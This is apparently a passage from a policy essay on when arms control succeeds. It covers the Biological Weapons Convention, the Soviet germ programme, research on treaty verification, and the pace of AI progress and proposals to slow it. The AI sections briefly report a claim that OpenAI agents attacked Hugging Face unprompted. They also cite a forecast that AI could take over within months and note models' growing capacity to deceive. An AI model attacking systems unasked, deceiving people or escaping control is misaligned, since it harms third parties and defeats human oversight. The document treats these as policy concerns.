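Governments had usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately, because armies had much less invested in them. The Soviet Union resisted until March 1971, then quickly agreed on a text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

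Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans equipment designed to use them in war. The convention has no list of banned germs, so a laboratory may grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but no government can justify keeping tonnes of it.

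In October 1972, six months after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, the American biochemist Paul Berg and two colleagues published the first account of joining DNA from different organisms in a test tube. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put recombined DNA into living bacteria, which copied it. Within a few years scientists could give a microbe properties that no natural strain had. A list of banned agents written in 1972 would soon have been out of date, but the wording of Article I already covered the new organisms. In 1986 the members confirmed that it applied to artificially altered agents as well as natural ones, and they have never had to amend it.

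Unlike the ABM Treaty's clause on future systems, the definition by purpose required no new agreement when the science changed, but it made breaches harder to prove. A missile silo can be identified by sight, but the same vat of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends.

The convention did not provide for inspections. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same vessels, and Moscow would not have accepted foreign inspectors anyway. Scharre and Lamberth note that a member who suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. But the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto any action there. An early British draft had provided for the UN to investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers left this out.

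### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme soon after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, had persuaded the country's leaders that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories.

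Scientists in these institutes worked on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax and on ways to produce smallpox in bulk. Kanatzhan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek, estimated that the whole programme had employed about 60,000 people, though other estimates are lower. Alibek and other former staff said they had believed that the American programme was continuing in secret despite Nixon's announcement, and the convention gave them no way to check.

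In early April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. When the United States asked about the outbreak the next year, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Many Western scientists, including Meselson, thought this was possible, since anthrax can spread through meat.

Meselson was able to investigate in 1992 with American and Russian colleagues. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and mapped where the victims had been during the daytime in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from a military laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The map ruled out meat as the source, because meat would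 have made people ill wherever it was sold. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector rather than through technical monitoring. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites.

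In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the offensive programme had continued and ordered it to stop. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the deaths there occurred, also said that military work had caused them. In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits to civilian sites ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Russian officials later went back to denying that there had been an offensive programme. Ford said in 2021 that Russia still had an illegal programme, which Russia denies. He noted that the United States had sanctioned three Russian institutes over it in August 2020.

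### The verification protocol of 2001

In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate an agreement that would add inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Its main provisions covered three kinds of check:

- Governments would declare their most relevant sites, including high-security laboratories and vaccine plants.
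- Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random to see whether the declarations were accurate.
- A member could demand an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that changes could not fix it. The Bush administration argued that a cheat could easily hide a small programme, while inspections would expose American defensive work and drug companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that no inspection system catches everything, and that cheating would be harder for a country that had to keep its declarations consistent for years. The talks collapsed because the other members did not want to go on without the United States.

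Six weeks later the New York Times revealed some of the defensive work. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without live agents, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether a terrorist could build one with commercially available equipment. American officials said both projects were legal because their purpose was defensive, though the United States would have reacted strongly if it had found the same objects in Russia. Some arms control lawyers thought the bomblet broke the ban on weapons designed to spread germs.

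The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members, who have still not agreed on inspections. Its permanent office has a few people, while the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500.

### What the Soviet violation shows about bans without inspection

American satellites detected the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which breached the ABM Treaty, while the Soviet Union was still building it. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, ran for almost two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and even a fatal accident in a large city did not expose it.

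Ordinary inspections might not have found it either. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. UN inspectors then had the right to search almost anywhere in the country, but still needed four years to force Iraq to admit that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Their best clue was import records showing that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. The Tóth draft would have given inspectors much weaker powers.

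The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention did less damage to American security than a hidden build-up of missiles might have done. Nixon had given up biological weapons before the convention existed, for reasons that did not depend on Soviet good faith, and the nuclear deterrent still protected the United States. An unverified ban is reasonable for a government that would give up the weapon even if its rivals cheated, but not for one that needs its rivals to stop too.

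Critics of the convention add that it made the Soviet programme more dangerous, because the West relaxed its defences while Biopreparat worked behind a civilian front. But no stronger agreement was available in 1972, and the ban gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for confronting Gorbachev after Pasechnik defected. Few other countries are known to have built biological arsenals since. It is hard to tell whether that is because of the ban or because most governments share Nixon's low opinion of the weapons.

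The convention's early date also had a drawback, because biology was about to advance rapidly and Ovchinnikov used that prospect to win support for the secret Soviet programme. Had biological weapons stopped improving in 1972, the Soviet Union would have been hiding a type of weapon that the United States had already examined and discarded. Because the convention defined what it banned by purpose, it still applied as the science advanced, but only inspectors or informants could have shown whether anyone was obeying it.

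## What studies of many treaties say about timing

The Soviet Union hid its germ programme from countries that had already signed a ban. Canfil argues that secrecy can also keep a country from wanting a ban. He is one of several researchers who have looked for patterns across many agreements or weapons. Most of them were not studying whether limits come after a weapon matures, so their results bear on that question only indirectly.

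### Why a leader learns too late

Canfil asks why states so often build a weapon before they limit it. The easy answer is that nobody can foresee all the harm a new technology will do. He thinks this is incomplete, because states do sometimes ban weapons in advance. His own explanation has four steps:

1. A state that is ahead on a new weapon keeps its work secret so that rivals cannot copy it.
2. The rivals hide their work too, so the leader cannot tell how far behind they are.
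3. By the time the leader finds out that a rival is close, the weapon is usually emerging or already in service.
4. The leader is then caught in a competition that it cannot win, and the chance of an early limit has gone.

This is why he expects early limits to appeal only to states that foresee losing their lead.

Uncertainty about a rival's progress can lead a state to refuse a ban it would otherwise accept. In the earlier example of two racing states, a state accepted a ban if its chance of winning was below 60 per cent. Suppose the leading state has a 90 per cent chance if its rival is far behind and a 50 per cent chance if its rival is close. It would accept a ban if it knew its rival was close, but if it thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of that, it puts its overall chance of winning at 78 per cent and refuses. It would accept only if it were more than 75 per cent sure that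 the rival was close. The rival could remove the doubt by showing its work, but that would give away its secrets and might spur the leader to hurry.

The history of MIRVs partly fits this account, since Kissinger pressed for a halt in 1973, when the Soviets were close to testing their own. But overestimates of Soviet progress had not persuaded Nixon to offer a test ban in 1969, and uncertainty about a rival can make a leader race harder.

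Besides his two case studies, Canfil uses data on early agreements since 1850. The abstract of the May 2026 revision does not give their number or their share of all arms control. In an earlier version, presented at a Harvard seminar, Canfil called early bans "far more common than even arms control proponents have suggested". In the 2026 abstract, he stresses that arms control mostly concerns weapons that at least one side already has. Both can be true if early bans are a minority, but a larger one than people had assumed.

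The explanation has changed more between versions than the description has. In the seminar version, leaders who feared the future used early bans as a hedge. They knew little about a new technology and relied on rival groups of advisers, each with bureaucratic reasons to speed up research or slow it down. Waiting would bring better information, but an adversary that had learned to use the technology by then might no longer want to negotiate.

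The American papers on the seabed treaty fit this earlier version better, because they record a disagreement among advisers and contain little sign that anyone expected the United States to lose its lead.

### What inspectors might learn

Even a leader who wants a limit must be able to check that the other side is keeping it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main obstacle. Two rivals that race and end up level have both wasted money, so each would gain from a deal that kept them level for less. A state can prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect its weapons, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why rivals fail to make such deals. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections may reveal too much, since inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

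In the model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches it. Cheating is worthwhile if the likely gain is larger than the likely loss of the deal's benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of secret work costs 2, a successful weapon brings a gain of 50, and the deal is worth 20 to the state that might cheat.

| Chance that a year's secret work succeeds | Expected profit from cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
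|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 25% |
| 40% | 18 | 83% |

The last column is the chance of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Once an attempt succeeds, the new weapon becomes known, which reveals the attempt.

A state that has never built a weapon will probably need years of work to do so, so moderately good intelligence may be enough to deter it. Coe and Vaynman point out that the more skilled a country is in nuclear technology, the more closely others must watch it. They add that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less checking than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less when a state already has a hundred. For both reasons, verification is harder when a state gives up a weapon it already knows how to make.

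There is also a limit to how much inspection a state can safely allow, and a deal is possible only if inspection within that limit would reassure the other side. The model implies that rivals could always agree, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating.

Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, three cases that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces in the early 1930s partly because they would have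 shown France how little Britain had in its stores. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction.

The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe come close to a controlled comparison, because the missiles changed little between them. The missiles were mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. In the 1980 to 1983 talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the 1985 to 1987 talks, the two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. They signed the treaty in December 1987. Soviet politics had also changed a great deal between the two rounds, so the new inspection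 plan was not the only difference.

The same problem affects Coe and Vaynman's explanation of SALT I. They argue that the American offer of a freeze failed in 1964, whereas a similar deal succeeded in 1972, because satellites had by then become good enough to count launchers. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in launchers, and the American total had stopped growing. One comparison cannot separate the effect of better satellites from the effects of these other changes. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the technology that had to mature was the one used to check compliance, which may develop much faster or slower than the weapon.

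### Telling a weapon from its civilian twin

Some weapons look like civilian goods at every stage of their development. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies, from artillery and railcars to cyber weapons. They rated how easily an observer could tell each technology's military form from its civilian one, based on its physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. They also rated how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used each technology. Inspections are riskier when a technology is widely used, because inspectors may learn about much else.

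| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: agreements with several possible ways of checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little intrusive inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone". States have banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

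Neither rating measures maturity, though both can change as a technology develops. Warships once resembled merchant ships more than they do now. A technology can also become more like its civilian counterparts if civilians adopt it, and then waiting makes a limit harder to check.

Vaynman and Volpe also answer the argument that states avoid limits because they cannot predict where a technology is going. They reply that an agreement can include flexible terms, and that states have failed to limit some weapons they understood well. The second reply shows that understanding a weapon is not enough to produce a limit, but it does not contradict the claim that a weapon must mature before arms control can succeed.

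Their ratings and the histories behind them depend on judgement. Coe and Vaynman cite the inspections of Germany after 1919 as evidence that intrusive checking of armies and aircraft could work, because British and French officials thought it had. The appendix by Vaynman and Volpe gives a less favourable account of these inspections. Allied inspectors had to cover some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods, and the firm Rheinmetall built artillery under cover of railway work.

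### Usefulness, horror and politics

Scharre and Lamberth study a broader set of cases, going back to ancient rules of war, and sort the influences on success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horror, which includes needless injury, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it in battle, whether they can see others obeying it, and how many of them must join. Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful only if it changed what states did.

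Maturity is not on their list or among the eight factors they report from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, which include a weapon's usefulness, whether anything else can do the same job, and whether an earlier treaty already covers it. Maturity could still matter indirectly, by affecting a weapon's usefulness.

Experience with a weapon may do little to help governments control it, as submarines show. After the First World War, governments agreed that a submarine must put a merchant ship's crew in safety before sinking the ship. They knew from four years of submarine warfare how hard the rule would be to follow. Scharre and Lamberth write that navies showed restraint at first in wartime, then abandoned it once the practical difficulties became plain.

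The Uppsala review by Wan and colleagues covers 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The review came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are rough. For example, it lists SALT among the treaties that built up independent inspection, although each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

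Maturity does not easily explain the drop after 2000, because missiles, warheads and nerve agents were no less mature in 2005 than in 1995. Relations between Washington and Moscow had worsened, and the easiest agreements may already have been in place.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713 and explains them mainly by politics. She argues that states are more likely to sign when upheaval inside a rival country makes them less sure of its intentions. A government that is 90 per cent certain its enemy will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If new leaders in the enemy country lower that certainty to 60 per cent, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with strict monitoring. Governments that trusted each other may respond to upheaval by turning an informal understanding into a written agreement with light checks.

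Her opening example is the 1987 missile treaty, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better inspection methods. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers had noted that scandal and an election defeat had weakened him. Both explanations can be true, since doubt may make leaders willing to try a deal and a good inspection plan may make the deal safe.

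### The limits that nobody signed

A list of treaties can't show whether waiting helps, even if most of them came late. Weapons usually spend many more years in service than in development, so there is more time to limit them after they mature. If a weapon is new for ten years and mature for fifty, for example, rivals have five times as long to agree on a limit after it matures.

| Stage | Total years for the ten weapons | Agreements | Agreements per 100 years |
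|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Mature | 500 | 25 | 5 |

In this hypothetical example, 25 of the 35 agreements come after the weapon matures, but in any given year rivals are twice as likely to agree while it is new. The real rates are unknown because treaty collections leave out the years in which rivals could have agreed but did not.

Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every agreement that states have proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they exist. Such a list can include failures, but not ideas that governments discussed only internally, such as the 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test.

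Vaynman and Volpe sample weapons instead of treaties, so they can include weapons that states never limited. But they include only weapons that states have used operationally. Their sample could therefore miss a weapon that an early ban kept from ever being used, unless it belonged to a broader type, as blinding lasers do.

A fair count of failures would include only technologies for which there is evidence that at least two rivals would have gained from a limit, so adding every technology without a treaty would not solve the problem. Vaynman and Volpe left out semiconductors, engines and electricity, among others. Including them would have made the theory look better, because nobody has limited them and most would fall in the dead zone, but states had little reason to limit them.

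None of these studies isolates maturity as a cause. That would require comparing weapons that had similar military value and were equally easy to check, but that states tried to limit at different stages. Military value and ease of checking usually vary along with timing. Blinding lasers were new and not very useful. The gas stocks that states gave up in 1993 were old, but they were also of limited use to most armies. MIRVs in 1969 were new and easy to check, but the United States wanted them badly.

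Small samples make the comparison harder still. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* examines 22 agreements since the First World War, looking for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 possible combinations, more than the number of agreements. Even a generous list of early limits since 1899 has only about eight: balloon bombing, gas shells, aircraft carriers, orbital weapons, seabed launchers, space-based missile defences, weather weapons and blinding lasers. Sorting those by whether the weapon was useful, whether a breach was visible and whether one side was clearly ahead would create eight groups, averaging one case each.

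## How fast AI is changing and whether a plateau is in sight

Historians can date the plateau in strategic warheads to around 1960 because they know what came afterwards. Nobody has that hindsight about AI, and people who expect limits on AI only after it plateaus seldom say what would have to level off.

A plateau in AI usually means that capabilities stop improving, so new models can do little that older ones could not. It could also mean that the cost of a given capability stops falling, or that rivals reach a stalemate while the models keep improving.

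Improvement in the best models and the fall in costs can stop at different times. If the best models stopped improving but costs kept falling, an ability that only a few companies can afford would reach thousands of smaller groups, and an agreement to limit it would need many more parties. If costs stopped falling but companies kept spending more, the best models would keep improving in a few very large data centres, which are easy to find.

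A flat score on one test is not a plateau in any of these senses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that individual benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that most new models score close to full marks and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

### Capabilities since 2023

To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which Epoch AI explains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, resembles a chess rating. Each model has a capability rating, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2 × (capability − 150))), which gives 12 per cent for a model rated 140, 50 per cent for one rated 150 and 88 per cent for one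 rated 160. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

| Release | Best model on the index at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |

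According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI had earlier dated the speed-up to April 2024, using data to December 2025, so the exact date depends on the method.

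The speed-up may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index itself, a set of mathematics tests, and the length of task that a model can complete half the time. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at unusual coding problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The index also has no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same gain in ability as one from 130 to 140.

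AI progress does not look like it is reaching a plateau. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. If measurement keeps getting harder, governments may have trouble recognising a plateau when one comes.

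### The falling cost of a given score

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries.

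Their best-known example is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is nearly a hundredfold a year, much faster than the average. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a yearly fall of about 25-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on another.

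Cheaper models also spread. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most capable models.

### Computing power and the gap between rivals

Growth in computing power has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, quarterly additions still double every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

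The index also measures the gap between American and Chinese models. In July 2026 the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157, a level an American model had first passed in early March. The gap was therefore a little over four months, down from more than seven in December 2025. The comparison covers only released models, and each score has a margin of error of two or three points.

A four-month lead would bring no usable advantage if the trailing side could always copy the result in time, but it might bring a large one if the leader's models were speeding up its own research, so a short gap does not necessarily mean a stalemate. The companies' spending suggests that they still think a lead is worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

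### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote a scenario called AI 2027, moved its forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

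| Method | Forecast for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, filtered to match the latest estimate of AI's effect on research | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in models' skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds their work | Mid-2028 |

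The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on information from one company. Most also extend a recent trend, and so assume that no plateau will interrupt it.

The biggest influence on the forecasts was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that AI's share falls below half once one counts the extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers.

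The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of their scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Until November even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

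### The case for a slowdown

The most detailed sceptical argument of 2026 is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so better AI may be necessary just to keep the pace steady. He estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

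The loop may be weak partly because experiments need more than labour. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that an engineer with AI help can write a test in hours instead of days but still has to wait for chips, power and clean data to run it. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, ten times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress only about 3.5 times faster.

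Energy and money in turn limit computing power. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The same page reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they must borrow, raise money from investors or slow down. If businesses adopt AI slowly, the revenue to repay those investors may come too late.

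Data could run short as well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If good text becomes scarce, the larger source of gains may run out, though some of the improvement came from choosing and filtering text more carefully.

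The reply is that these limits might slow growth but do not show that it is about to stop. Naam himself expects progress to be incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a related objection, that many new algorithms help only in very large training runs and so need ever more computing power. He accepts that this slows self-improvement but thinks the effect is probably small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

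Companies can also improve models without enlarging the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Tillman (2026) describes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* models that perform better as users let them use more computing power on a task, even beyond the most they used on any task in training.

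The effect of a shortage of chips or electricity therefore depends on how much of recent progress came from added computing power. If Tadepalli is right that computing power explains much of Anthropic's speed-up, a shortage would slow progress noticeably. It would matter less if algorithms matter more and AI can find them with few experiments.

### Thirty months at constant rates

The SALT I talks lasted 30 months. The table below illustrates how much AI would change during talks of that length if it continued at the yearly rates researchers have estimated. It is not a forecast.

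| What changes | Yearly rate | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given score, Roodman's average | Falls 13-fold | About 600 times cheaper |
| Cost of a given score, slowest rate above | Falls 3.2-fold | About 19 times cheaper |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Epoch AI's estimate | Rises 6-fold | About 88 times as efficient |
| Algorithmic efficiency, from Patel and Han's small models | Rises 1.9-fold | About 5 times as efficient |
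| Best score on the capabilities index | Rises 14 points | 35 points higher |

The first figure is 13 to the power 2.5, because 30 months is two and a half years. Multiplying the rows together would double-count some of the progress, since better algorithms are one reason costs fall. A rise of 35 points is almost the whole gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

These efficiency gains would weaken any fixed limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose two governments began talks on a ceiling of 10^26 operations and signed the treaty 30 months later. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a model trained just under the ceiling at signing would match one that would have taken 8.8 × 10^27 operations when the talks began. The treaty would therefore allow models that the negotiators had meant to stop. Companies already do a great deal below the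 10^26 ceiling. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

The slower estimate is based on small models and public methods and omits the later stages of training, so it probably understates what leading companies achieve. But even a fivefold drift would be awkward for a treaty that took years to negotiate and was meant to last for years more.

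### Waiting until after the danger

A technology may become dangerous long before it stops improving. Warheads reached their yield-to-weight limit about 15 years after Hiroshima, when both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs. Governments that waited for that plateau before limiting nuclear weapons would have missed the chance to prevent the hydrogen bomb.

AI may leave less time for arms control than nuclear weapons did, because warheads did not design their own successors. If AI systems take over AI research, capabilities could go from manageable to dangerous faster than a treaty can be negotiated. Talks that began in December 2026 and went at the pace of SALT I would end in June 2029, up to two and a half years after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a cap on research computing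 from January 2027 would delay rapid self-improvement by only about a year. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies will not have learned by then how to make such a system do what people intend. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

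This argument is only as strong as the forecasts behind it, and Naam's objections apply to them. But it requires only that some dangerous ability arrive before the technology levels off, which could happen at the present rate of progress, without an intelligence explosion.

Waiting for a plateau is also difficult in practice, because a temporary slowdown can look like one. The best index score rose by only four points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A government might have mistaken this for a plateau, but three months later reasoning models more than doubled the rate of improvement.

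### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

The argument against early limits on AI is that nobody yet knows what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A company could therefore keep to a limit on loss and put its effort into reinforcement learning, much as the superpowers kept to their launcher limits and added warheads.

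A ceiling on training compute has a similar gap, since it does not cover the computing power a model uses when it runs. Negotiators in 2023 could easily have overlooked this because reasoning models did not yet exist. Besides failing to work, a badly aimed rule uses up political support and may reassure governments that have no reason to feel safe.

These are good reasons to write early rules that the parties can change, or to define them by purpose, as the biological weapons ban does, but they are weaker reasons to wait. The League of Nations commission that could not agree on how to measure air forces in 1927 would not have found the task easier ten years later, when aircraft were faster and every major power had more of them. The main source of AI progress has changed at least once since 2023, from larger training runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and it may change again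 before anyone agrees on how to measure the current one.

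## Limits on AI proposed or agreed while it is still advancing

Limits on AI set now must still work after the models improve. Companies, researchers and governments proposed several in the autumn of 2026. Some would slow the rate of improvement without capping capability. Others would set a cap and raise it as safety work catches up, or let a regulator change the limit. The United States and China have dealt with military use of AI and how they warn each other of accidents, but have not limited the models themselves. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China also slow China's progress, but Washington imposes them without China's consent.

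### A waiting period before AI improves AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and oversight could keep up. He gave two reasons for this "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

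Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time had only a limited ability to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. This argument supports waiting only until dangerous behaviour appears in systems that people can examine, which can happen long before progress plateaus.

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law requiring the leading AI companies to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing, and have evaluators working inside each company. Its most unusual element is a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models,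 and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

If a company must wait a fixed time before using each new model in its research, the wait delays its progress more as the models become more useful. Suppose a company produces a new model every 90 days, and each one speeds up its research by 20 per cent. If its researchers have to use the old model for the first 60 days, the next model arrives 10 days late. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would make the next one 30 days late. The limit automatically becomes stricter as self-improvement speeds up, and nobody has to predict how capable the models will be.

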